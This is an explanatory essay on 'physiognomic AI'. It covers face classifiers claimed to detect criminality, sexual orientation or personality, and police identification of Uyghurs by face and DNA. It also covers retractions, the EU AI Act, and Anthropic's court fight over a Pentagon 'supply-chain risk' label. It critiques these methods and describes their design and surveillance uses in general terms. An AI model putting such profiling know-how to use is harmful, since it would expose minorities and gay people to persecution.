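Photographs of faces are much easier to get than genetic data. A company that ranks embryos needs their DNA, and a researcher who wants genetic data usually has to accept the terms of whoever holds it. Since 2016, several groups have applied machine learning to photographs of faces to guess whether people are criminals, whether they are gay, or what their personalities are like. Galton tried something similar with convicts in the 1870s and found less than he had hoped.

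### Galton's composites

Galton (1909) recalled in *Composite portraits and stereoscopic maps*, a chapter of his memoirs, that the prison inspector Sir Edmund Du Cane had asked him to find the types of face, "if there be any", that went with different kinds of crime. Du Cane gave him a large collection of prisoners' photographs.

Galton's 1879 paper *Composite Portraits* describes how he combined photographs of different faces into one image. He pricked two pinholes in each photograph so that the eyes lined up when he hung the pictures on the same pair of pins. If one picture needed an exposure of 80 seconds, he exposed eight pictures on the same plate for ten seconds each. Features that most of the faces shared came out dark and sharp, and individual peculiarities almost vanished. He thought the method's great merit was its "mechanical precision", because an artist drawing a typical face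 would be swayed by whichever cases had struck him.

Francis Galton's first composite portraits combined photographs of men convicted of murder, manslaughter or violent robbery, and they were better looking than the men themselves. He wrote that the "special villainous irregularities" had disappeared, leaving the "common humanity" underneath. In *Description of the Composites*, a passage from the 1883 book in which he coined the word "eugenics", he called the convict portraits "interesting negatively rather than positively" and saw "no villainy written on them". He still believed that criminals look different. He maintained that the individual faces were villainous, but "villainous in different ways", and that the humanity they shared was "of a low type".

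An average can hide differences. Suppose that half the members of a group have unusually long noses and the other half unusually short ones. Their composite will have an ordinary nose, but measuring each nose would distinguish the group from one in which every nose was ordinary. Galton's result therefore did not prove that criminals have no distinctive faces, but he had looked for a criminal type and had not found one.

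### From a face to a list of numbers

da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, traces the steps in a typical modern face recognition system. The software finds a face in a picture, marks five points on it and uses them to straighten and crop the face to a standard square of 12,544 pixels. A neural network, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable weights, then reduces the square to 512 numbers. Engineers train the network on photographs of known people, adjusting the weights until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists of numbers and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.

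That training does not involve character, so to predict a trait, researchers take photographs already labelled, for example, "criminal" or "non-criminal", and look for a way of combining the numbers that gives one label a high score and the other a low score. Fisher's discriminant separated species of iris in the same way. In *Author Note*, a commentary on their own study of sexual orientation, Kosinski and Wang stress that the information was already in the output of ordinary face recognition software and that they only extracted it.

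The classifier will use any difference between the two sets of photographs that helps to predict the label. The difference may be in the faces, or in the camera, the lighting or the haircut, and the accuracy figure is not enough to tell which.

### Criminals and non-criminals

Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University released "Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images" in November 2016. They had 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without beards or scars, and they labelled 730 of them criminals. Their best classifier was right 89.5 per cent of the time, while calling everyone a non-criminal would have been right 61 per cent of the time. They wrote that an algorithm has "no biases whatsoever", much as Galton had praised his camera.

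The photographs of criminals all came from the police, and the rest came from the web, where many had been taken for the sites of firms such as estate agents and lawyers. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) conceded that they had not been able to control for social class and that their accuracy would probably drop if they did. The labels were also doubtful, because the original paper calls the 730 men in the police photographs convicted criminals, but 330 of the pictures came from notices about wanted suspects.

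Wu and Zhang tried to test their result. When they gave the photographs random labels, the classifiers did no better than chance, which shows that the classifiers had not simply memorised the pictures. But random labels also mix the police photographs with the web ones, so the test could not show whether the classifiers had learned to tell the two sources apart. Wu and Zhang also added visible noise to hide any trace of the camera, and accuracy fell to 77 per cent, but such noise would not hide a difference in expression.

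Facial expression could explain much of the difference Wu and Zhang found. They measured the criminals' upper lips as about 20 per cent more curved than the other men's, and the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth as about 23 per cent narrower. A slight smile flattens the upper lip and widens that angle, and critics suggested that the program had learned to spot smiles. Wu and Zhang answered that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only faces that looked "somewhat more relaxed". They admitted that they had not controlled for such faint expressions, which are probably more common when men pose for their firm's website.

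They also made average faces of the two groups and, like Galton, found hardly anything criminal in them. They concluded that law-abiding men resemble one another while criminals differ from the norm in several directions. One cannot tell from their data whether the faces differ in this way or whether the police and the web sources produced their pictures differently.

In 2020 Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall reported 97 per cent accuracy in identifying criminals in the *Journal of Big Data*, using 5,000 police mugshots and 5,000 other faces. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, by Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), identified flaws in the study's data. The mugshots were all printed photographs that one type of camera had digitised in black and white. The other pictures were taken directly of live people, came from five other collections and were originally in colour. About 4 per cent of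 the mugshots were of women, compared with 25 per cent of the other faces. Police also take a mugshot when they arrest someone, whether or not the person is guilty.

Bowyer and colleagues then showed that a classifier's high accuracy can be misleading. They trained a simple classifier on 1,721 mugshots from the same collection and 1,721 photographs from a set of faces gathered from the web, and it told new pictures from the two sources apart with 96 per cent accuracy. When they tested it on 689 portraits from a third collection, whose subjects were very unlikely to have criminal records, it classified 63 per cent of them as criminals.

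They also argue that a better dataset could not make the idea work. Given photographs of one man before he thinks of a crime, after he plans it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release, a researcher would have to decide which ones show a criminal. No answer makes sense unless a plan or a conviction changes a person's face, or criminals are born with recognisable faces. Laws also change, so a man who smokes marijuana can stop being a criminal without changing at all. This refutes the idea of a general criminal face. A weak statistical link is still possible, for example if courts more readily convict people who look threatening, but a program that found one would be measuring the courts' prejudice.

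### Sexual orientation

Kosinski and Wang, then both at Stanford University, published their study in a leading psychology journal in 2018. They avoided the worst fault of the criminality research by taking their gay and straight faces from the same American dating website. Their 35,326 photographs showed white users who had stated whether they were looking for men or women. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, their classifier identified the gay man 81 per cent of the time. The figure for women was 71 per cent. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women.

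Part of their evidence was that a classifier that used only the outline of the face still did better than chance. They argued that people cannot easily change the contour of their jaw by grooming, and took the result to support the theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and the face. In their commentary, they say that the study was not about the origins of sexual orientation and doesn't prove the theory.

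Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that the study's composite faces differed in obvious ways unrelated to bone structure. The composite of straight women, for instance, seemed to wear eyeshadow. Camera angle also changes how a face looks, since a picture taken from below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead. When they surveyed people about their grooming and lifestyle, eight yes-or-no answers identified lesbians about as well as the study's algorithm had from a single photograph.

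In *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, Leuner (2019) repeated the work with 20,910 new photographs from dating sites, this time without limiting them to one race or country. He also trained a model on pictures so blurred that they showed little more than the main colours of the face and background.

| Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges, Kosinski and Wang | 61% | 54% |
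| Neural network, Kosinski and Wang (one photograph) | 81% | 71% |
| Neural network, Leuner | 68% | 77% |
| Shape of the face only, Leuner | 62% | 72% |
| Heavily blurred photographs, Leuner | 63% | 72% |

The blurred pictures were as informative as the shape of the face. Men were also easier to classify than women in the first study but harder in the second. If a stable feature of the face produced most of the signal, which sex was easier to classify should not depend on which websites the researchers used. But Leuner's results do not support every objection. Head angle was not correlated with sexual orientation in his photographs, and his models still worked when he allowed for glasses and facial hair.

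Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, went further by covering each face until only a thin border of background was left. A classifier still did better than chance. So did one given only three numbers, for the brightness of the red, green and blue in each picture. Gay men had uploaded brighter photographs on average, and gay users were more likely to wear glasses. Kosinski and Wang cite both studies as successful replications. They are in the sense that gay and straight people's dating photographs do differ, but neither study shows that the difference is in the face.

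A question about the original data remains unresolved. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, Andrew Gelman passed on an anonymous reanalysis that he had not checked himself. Its accuracy fell below 57 per cent after the critics reshuffled the published file and repeated the selection of photographs. Kosinski and Wang had altered the public file slightly to protect people's anonymity, though they expected this to make only a minimal difference. The later studies used other photographs, so this question does not affect their findings.

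### Personality and pay

Researchers have since turned to traits that interest employers. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, a January 2025 working paper by the economists Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan, Marina Niessner and Kelly Shue, studied 96,000 graduates of American business schools. The economists applied an earlier team's method to the graduates' LinkedIn photographs to estimate the "Big Five" personality traits, which include conscientiousness and extraversion. The estimates predicted the rank of a graduate's school, as well as later pay and seniority. They were only modestly related to grades and test scores, so they could give an employer some information that those did not.

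The earlier team had trained its networks on photographs of volunteers who had filled in a personality questionnaire. The networks' estimates correlated with the volunteers' answers at about 0.24 on average, and so accounted for roughly 6 per cent of the variation. The link with pay is therefore unlikely to come mainly from personality as the questionnaire measures it. People choose a LinkedIn picture with employers in mind, and a good portrait takes money and some knowledge of what employers like.

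A harder problem is that employers see faces too. Bowyer and colleagues describe the Princeton psychologist Alexander Todorov's finding that people largely agree about which strangers look trustworthy or dominant, though this doesn't make them right. If recruiters prefer applicants who look conscientious, those applicants will earn more, and a program that copies the recruiters' first impressions will predict their pay even if it detects nothing about their character. Adjusting for age or photo quality would not solve this, because the recruiters' preference itself affects pay.

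Guenzel and colleagues warn that using their method to screen applicants would raise the problem of discrimination. Such screening would also come close to coercive classification, since few people who need a job can refuse to show their face. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) names Faception and HireVue as firms that sell judgements of this kind to employers. HireVue, which runs video interviews, had announced in 2021 that it no longer analysed applicants' faces.

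### What a 90 per cent accurate test would do

Suppose that someone did build a fair test for a trait that 1 per cent of people have. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the trait whom it flags, is 90 per cent. Its specificity, the share of people without the trait whom it correctly leaves alone, is also 90 per cent. Applied to 10,000 people, it would give these results:

| | Have the trait | Do not have it | Total |
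|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 people flagged, about 8 per cent, have the trait. The test is usually right about any one person, but there are 99 times as many people without the trait as with it, so false positives far outnumber true positives. Raising the specificity to 99 per cent would bring the share to just under half.

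Wu and Zhang made the same calculation to calm their critics. They put China's crime rate at 0.36 per cent and assumed that their classifier flagged 89 per cent of criminals and 7 per cent of other men, so a man it flagged would have a 4.39 per cent chance of being a criminal. They added that they strongly opposed any practical use. The calculation does show that nobody should use the classifier, but it relies on the 89 per cent figure, and the way they collected their photographs gives no reason to trust that figure.

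It is easy to underestimate how many people such a system would wrongly flag. Sublime estimates that if 1 per cent of London's 9.6 million residents were criminals, a system with 90 per cent accuracy, precision and recall would wrongly flag 9,600 people. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait, so he has assumed that nine in ten of those flagged are criminals. A test with 90 per cent specificity, which wrongly flags 10 per cent of people without the trait, would wrongly flag about 950,000.

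Low base rates do not make such a program harmless, though. Kosinski and Wang describe a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier as accurate as theirs was with five photographs of each man. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 would be gay, as would nine of the top ten. A government that wanted to persecute gay men and did not mind missing most of them could target only the men with the highest scores.

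### The 2020 letter and the conferences' rules

In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that it said could predict "if someone is a criminal based solely on a picture of their face", with 80 per cent accuracy and "no racial bias". The university said the software was meant to help the police and that Springer, a large scientific publisher, would publish the research. After an outcry, the university took the announcement down at the researchers' request.

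In June the Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter to Springer that more than 2,000 researchers and others eventually signed. The signatories argued that records of arrests and convictions reflect whom the police stop and whom the courts punish, so a program trained on them cannot be free of racial bias. They asked Springer to withdraw any offer to publish the paper and to condemn this use of crime data, and they asked all publishers to refuse similar work. Springer replied that it had never accepted the paper and that the editor had decided on 16 June, after peer review, to reject it. The letter came out after that date, so it probably did not cause the rejection, although people had been protesting the announcement for weeks.

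Hashemi and Hall retracted their paper the same summer. The stated reason was that they had not sought ethics approval for research on people's biometric data, not that their mugshots and ordinary photographs came from different sources. A reader of the retraction could therefore still think the 97 per cent accuracy was sound.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began to require a statement about the wider effects of each paper. Its organisers sent 13 of more than 9,000 submissions to ethics reviewers and rejected four on ethical grounds. They accepted several others only on condition that the researchers made changes such as removing a problematic dataset. In 2021 the conference replaced the statement with a checklist. On the 2025 checklist, researchers had to say whether their work followed the conference's code of ethics and whether they had discussed possible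 harms. The organisers rejected papers without the checklist, but an answer of "no" was not in itself a reason for rejection. Under the code, surveillance should not be used to predict protected categories, which would include sexual orientation but not criminality or personality. ICML, another large conference, has required an impact statement since 2024 but has offered a ready-made sentence to researchers who think their work has no consequences worth discussing.

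These rules would not have covered the studies above. Wu and Zhang posted theirs online without peer review, the economists released a working paper, and the other two appeared in journals. Stanford's ethics board did approve Kosinski and Wang's study. But under American federal rules, such boards are supposed to weigh the risks to the people being studied, not the long-range effects of applying the findings, which were the main worry here.

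Bowyer and colleagues propose a simpler rule of rejecting any paper in which pictures with different labels come from entirely different sources. A reviewer could apply it in minutes without taking a position on ethics. It would have stopped both criminality studies, though not the one on sexual orientation. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that researchers who still want to look for a criminal face compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record.

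Criticism has had a clearer effect on datasets. In her University College Dublin doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) reports that an audit she took part in led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures whose labels included offensive categories.

### Whether this revives eugenic science

Luke Stark, a media scholar, and Jevan Hutson, a lawyer, popularised the term "physiognomic AI" and have urged lawmakers to stop the practice from spreading. da Hora summarises their definition as inferring character or social outcomes from physical characteristics. Physiognomy is the old belief that a person's face reveals their character. In the nineteenth century, the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso built on it a theory that criminals are born and can be identified by their bodies. Hashemi and Hall named him as an inspiration. Sublime argues that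 such programs are discredited sciences made to look modern, and Birhane accuses her field of "collective amnesia" about its past.

The comparison is most convincing where the mistakes are the same. According to Bowyer and colleagues, Lombroso's work lost its standing because he lacked valid control groups, and Wu and Zhang had the same problem when they compared police photographs with company portraits. Pearson had similarly compared Jewish and Gentile children from different schools.

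Birhane objects more generally that it is impossible in principle to predict complex human behaviour precisely. Even if she is right, an imprecise program can still do better than chance, as the classifiers of dating photographs did.

da Hora objects to something earlier in the process. She argues that reducing a face to numbers is already a kind of violence, whatever anyone infers from them, and that the method has not changed since Galton's composites. Technically, the two are closer to opposites. Galton's camera blended many people until their peculiarities vanished, while engineers train a recognition network to keep the peculiarities that distinguish one person from another. He did try something nearer to that around 1900, when he laid a negative of a composite over a portrait to cancel everything typical in it. He gave up because what remained was "a jumble".

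A method's origins in eugenics do not make it false, as the earlier dispute about correlation also showed. Bowyer and colleagues, who think the idea of a criminal face is an illusion, accept that software can estimate age, body mass index and some health conditions from faces with reasonable accuracy. Each claim needs to be tested separately, and the history helps mostly by showing which faults to look for.

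Kosinski and Wang think their critics have misjudged the danger. They say they would be delighted to be wrong, but published because companies and governments already had the tools. In their view, calling the work pseudoscience could reassure people who ought to be worried. Leuner reports Todorov's reply that even talking about such inferences may encourage repressive governments to try them. Both could be right. When Leuner wrote, at least eight countries punished homosexual acts with death. If police there use such a program to pick out a man as gay, he is in danger whether it relied on his jaw, his glasses or the brightness of his photograph.

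The explanation does affect which photographs are dangerous. If a program relies on how people present themselves to possible partners, it should do worse on passport pictures, which people don't take to attract a partner. Kosinski and Wang reported similar accuracy on Facebook profiles, but people choose those pictures too. Dawei Wang found that masking or blurring a picture does not reliably protect the person in it, and he wants companies and governments to take over responsibility for protecting privacy. Kosinski and Wang doubt that any law can keep such information private and would rely on human rights and tolerance instead, but neither approach protects people when their own government is the threat.

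## Ethnic identification by police and limits on state use of AI

The clearest modern case of coercive classification comes from Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most of the country's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people, live. From 2017 the authorities detained, by most estimates, a million or more Uyghurs and members of other Muslim minorities. The government called the camps vocational training centres and said at the end of 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

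DNA analysis and software that labels faces by ethnicity can both help police identify Uyghurs. Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity, so an officer who has stopped someone needs neither. But the software can pick people out of a crowd without anyone stopping them, and a laboratory can test a trace of blood left by a person nobody saw.

### Labelling faces

Engineers can build an ethnicity detector on top of ordinary face recognition by using photographs labelled by ethnicity. Kosinski and Wang used the same approach to build a detector for sexual orientation. The detector gives every new face a score for "Uyghur", and the operator decides how high a score sets off an alarm.

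Academic researchers openly published work on identifying ethnicity from faces. In 2018 Wanquan Liu of Curtin University in Australia and three colleagues at Chinese universities published "Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition" in a Wiley journal. They photographed 300 Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students, according to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*. They found that a T-shaped region of the face, covering the eyebrows, eyes and nose, was "quite effective" for telling the groups apart. The Chinese government paid for the study. The Jakarta Post's *Aussie uni says Chinese Uyghur study breached ethics code* (2021) quotes the researchers' view that face recognition had "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security". Coda Story found an earlier study of Uyghur faces, from Xinjiang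 University in 2017.

Companies were selling the same capability. In April 2019 The New York Times reported that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had run 500,000 checks in one month on whether faces were Uyghur. One supplier, CloudWalk, advertised that its system would raise an alarm if one Uyghur lived in a neighbourhood and six appeared there within 20 days. Later that year IPVM, which covers the surveillance industry, found that the camera maker Hikvision was marketing a model that detected Uyghurs. In 2020 it found a Huawei document recording that software from the company Megvii had passed a test of a "Uyghur alarm". Huawei said this was only a test. The Sanmenxia report is the strongest evidence of these because it describes what police did, not just what companies offered.

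Most of the alarms in a city like Sanmenxia would probably be false. Suppose that 1 scan in 1,000 is of a Uyghur, and that the program correctly classifies 95 per cent of scans of Uyghurs and 95 per cent of all other scans. In 500,000 scans, it would correctly flag 475 and wrongly flag 24,975, so fewer than 2 alarms in 100 would be right. Police may not mind the false alarms if they only want to know whom to check, since an identity card settles each case. But the flagged Uyghurs would still draw police attention because of their ethnicity.

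### Inferring ancestry from DNA

One genetic marker is weak evidence of ancestry, but many weak markers add up. Suppose that a variant makes up 60 per cent of the copies of a gene in population A and 30 per cent in population B. Each copy of the variant that a laboratory finds is twice as probable if the person belongs to A (0.6/0.3). Each copy of the other version is only four-sevenths as probable (0.4/0.7). With 30 independent markers of this kind the laboratory reads 60 copies, and in a typical member of A, 36 of them will be the variant:

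2³⁶ × (4/7)²⁴ ≈ 100,000

The person's DNA is therefore about 100,000 times more probable in A than in B. Real populations are seldom so distinct, and results for people of mixed ancestry are ambiguous. The calculation also requires knowing how common each variant is in each group, so somebody first has to collect DNA samples from their members.

Forensic geneticists published many such samples from Chinese minorities. South China Morning Post's *China's genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns* reports that Yves Moreau, a bioinformatician at the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium, reviewed 529 papers on the population genetics of China published between 2011 and 2018. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Signs of forced consent* reports his finding that more than 20 per cent focused on Uyghurs, who are less than 1 per cent of the population. In two 2019 papers,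 researchers went beyond ancestry and tried to predict a person's appearance from DNA, using samples from hundreds of Uyghurs. Center for Genetics and Society's *Two scientific journals retract articles involving Chinese DNA research* notes that Li Caixia, the chief forensic scientist at China's Ministry of Public Security, was among their authors.

The police also collected DNA directly. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that officials in Xinjiang were taking DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65, in some cases during free health checks. Qelbinur Sidiq testified at an unofficial tribunal in London in 2021 that the authorities had made her give blood, fingerprints and a retina scan in 2016, according to Radio Free Asia's *Retracted study was based on unethically collected Uyghur DNA samples, experts contend*.

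### From a flag to a camp

Police in Xinjiang used data to identify people for detention through a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered its mobile app in 2019 and found instructions for officers to investigate people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. According to an internal bulletin that journalists later obtained, the platform produced 24,412 "suspicious" names in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of those people, nearly two-thirds, to "education and training" and detained another 706 as criminal suspects.

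These documents do not show officials detaining anyone because a camera or a DNA test had labelled them Uyghur. The platform drew on many records, and officers in Xinjiang already knew people's ethnicity. The face and DNA methods played a more limited part. They extended the same suspicion to places where police lacked that information, and the compulsory samples linked a whole population to its police files. Moreau calls the collection of such data "part of the architecture of social control" and thinks it works partly through psychological pressure, which it could exert even if police seldom looked at the samples.

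### Moreau's campaign over consent

Moreau began in 2016 with Kuwait, which had decided to collect DNA from all its citizens and visitors. He asked the European Society of Human Genetics to object. After criticism at home and abroad, Kuwait dropped the programme, and its constitutional court struck down the law in 2017. China had no court or legislature that might do the same, so Moreau turned to journals. By 2020 he had a dossier of about 80 papers. He told Retraction Watch (*Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted*, 2020) that more than 100 articles on the forensic genetics of Tibetans and Muslim minorities had a co-author from the Chinese police, the judiciary or a related institution.

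His formal complaint was about consent. Journals require researchers to show that people agreed to take part, and he argued that nobody in Xinjiang could freely refuse a police officer, whatever form they signed. Springer Nature retracted the two papers on predicting appearance in August and September 2021 because the researchers could not show that Uyghurs had consented. That December, its journal *Human Genetics* retracted a third paper, on genetic variation across China's ethnic groups. The Intercept (2021) called the retraction rare and reported that three authors, including both lead authors, had agreed to it.

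Publishers had retracted 30 papers by early 2024, *Pesquisa FAPESP* reports. The total may have risen since. *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 of them together that February after finding inconsistencies between the consent documents and the published research. By then, at least 70 other papers had been under investigation for more than two years, delays that Moreau called "editorial misconduct". *PLOS ONE*, by contrast, took three months to retract a study of Tibetans' blood samples.

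Some editors disagreed with him. The publisher MDPI examined seven papers in its journal *Genes* and found no ethical fault. Dennis McNevin, an Australian forensic scientist who had co-written one of the questioned papers, said that police often help with this kind of research. That is true in many countries, and a police co-author doesn't prove coercion. In 2022, Springer Nature removed the anonymised data of 1,842 people from McNevin's paper because they had not consented to the data being published.

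Supporters of the consent rule admit that if no Uyghur's consent can count as free, no paper that uses Uyghur samples can pass, and Uyghurs will be missing from the genetic databases that doctors and other researchers use. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that advisers to the International Society for Forensic Genetics nonetheless suggested in 2023 that curators should discard data whenever there was a high chance that people had not consented.

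Editors were less consistent about the face-analysis papers. Australian television raised doubts in 2019 about whether the students in Liu's study had consented. Wiley published an expression of concern in September 2020, but also defended the study on the grounds that it "bridges artificial intelligence and physical anthropology". Curtin University investigated, found that Liu had no ethics approval and that the students had not given informed consent, and asked Wiley "multiple times" to retract. In September 2021 Wiley was still reviewing the request. By then *IEEE Access* had already retracted another paper based on the same photographs, as Ross reports in *Chinese facial recognition scholar 'ignored questions, went home'*. Both were journal papers, so a conference's ethics rules would not have applied.

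### What the retractions changed

Police hold their own DNA samples and can still use a published method after a journal retracts the paper. In September 2022, a year after the first Springer Nature retractions, Human Rights Watch reported mass DNA collection in Tibet. There is no sign that any Chinese police force deleted a sample because of a retraction.

Moreau also wanted to deny credit to researchers who work within a system of oppression. Chinese academics gain promotion partly through international publications, so losing that credit may have made the work less attractive, though nobody has measured the effect. Publishers did change their rules. MDPI, which retracted none of the papers Moreau complained about, began in 2021 to examine studies of vulnerable groups more closely. But when publishers did retract papers, the reason they gave was nearly always consent, so a researcher could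 conclude from the notices that better paperwork would have made a method for identifying Uyghurs acceptable.

Suppliers could affect the police more directly, but they acted slowly. Thermo Fisher, an American maker of DNA-testing equipment, stopped selling it in Xinjiang in February 2019. It kept supplying police elsewhere in China and stopped sales in Tibet only at the end of 2023. In 2021 The New York Times found that police in Xinjiang were still buying American equipment through Chinese firms. The United States government had put Hikvision, Megvii and several other surveillance companies on an export blacklist in October 2019. The blacklist made it harder for them to buy American components but could not stop them from selling to their own government.

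### Limits that companies set

In June 2020, within weeks of George Floyd's death, three American companies chose to limit or stop offering face recognition. IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, Amazon paused police use of its Rekognition service for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until a federal law governed it, which Congress has still not passed.

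Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and neither it nor Microsoft appears to have lifted its restriction. In 2024 Microsoft extended its restriction to the OpenAI models it sells. But the companies also decide what their promises cover. When the Justice Department disclosed in 2024 that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition, Amazon said that its pause applied to police comparing faces in criminal investigations. IBM said in 2020 that it opposed face recognition for mass surveillance, but in 2023 it won a contract to build a biometric matching system for the British Home Office. American police could also buy from specialist firms such as Clearview AI, which never joined the pause.

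Google made a broader promise and later withdrew it. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software to detect and track vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* quotes their demand for a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology". The company let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it deleted these prohibitions, which it could do without asking the employees whose protest had won them. The new text commits Google to human oversight and to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together to protect national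 security.

### The European Union's bans

A law can't be dropped by the company it restrains. The European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses since 2 February 2025, and three of the bans bear directly on the cases above:

| Banned use | Main exception |
|---|---|
| Inferring a person's race, politics, religion, trade union membership or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, including in law enforcement |
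| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Helping a human assess a suspect from objective facts linked to a crime |
| Identifying people in public by live face recognition for law enforcement | Searching for certain victims and serious suspects, or preventing an imminent attack |

Police in the EU could not lawfully buy a program that claims to spot future criminals by their faces, because it would rest on personal characteristics alone. A camera that labels passers-by as Uyghur would fall under the first ban, although the exception for labelling data in law enforcement leaves some room for argument about stored pictures. It is less clear whether DNA counts as biometric data, which the Act defines by physical and behavioural characteristics, with faces and fingerprints as examples. European privacy law treats genetic data separately.

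The word "solely" weakens the ban on crime prediction, because a police force that adds one verifiable fact to a personality profile can argue that the ban doesn't apply. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. China justifies its measures in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism, and a European government could try to use the exemption by making the same claim for a similar system. Human rights groups also complained while the law was passing about exports, and the Act does not clearly stop a European firm from exporting a system that it could not sell at home.

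A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines could be imposed from August 2025, but many member states were late in naming the authorities responsible, and none of those authorities appears to have announced a fine for breaking a ban.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, Anthropic tried to limit by contract how its own government could use Claude, its family of AI models. In 2024 the Department of Defense, since restyled the Department of War, started to use Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited the Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that attack without human control.

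In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and said in a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that officials were threatening both to call it a security risk and to force it to supply Claude as essential to national security. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and the department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

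The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the restrictions would have prevented little that it wanted to do. The Department objected to a supplier having the power to impose them. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes an official named Blanche as writing that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department, "not a tech company".

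Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed account of the appeal, describes the more specific reasons Under Secretary Emil Michael gave in a memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

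Anthropic feared that "lawful" covered too much. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it practical to combine them into a picture of each person's life. A related brief by two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), described how much data the Department and other agencies already collect. But Anthropic's limit protected only Americans, and would have left the Department free to use Claude for surveillance of a foreign population.

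#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. She found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech and rested on an "empty invocation of national security", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures before her.

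The other law, from 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions made under it. On 25 September a panel of that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to deny or disrupt its operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that a company can "manipulate" its product without any bad motive, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department could not keep using old versions for ever.

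The panel also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech, but said the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Lin and the panel thus disagreed about the Department's motive, but the panel said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Henderson's reading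 fits the list of verbs better. The majority had a fair practical point, since a department at war can lose a tool as completely to an honest supplier as to a hostile one, but the Department could have met that risk by cancelling the contract and buying from another supplier. The label also kept other military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Department.

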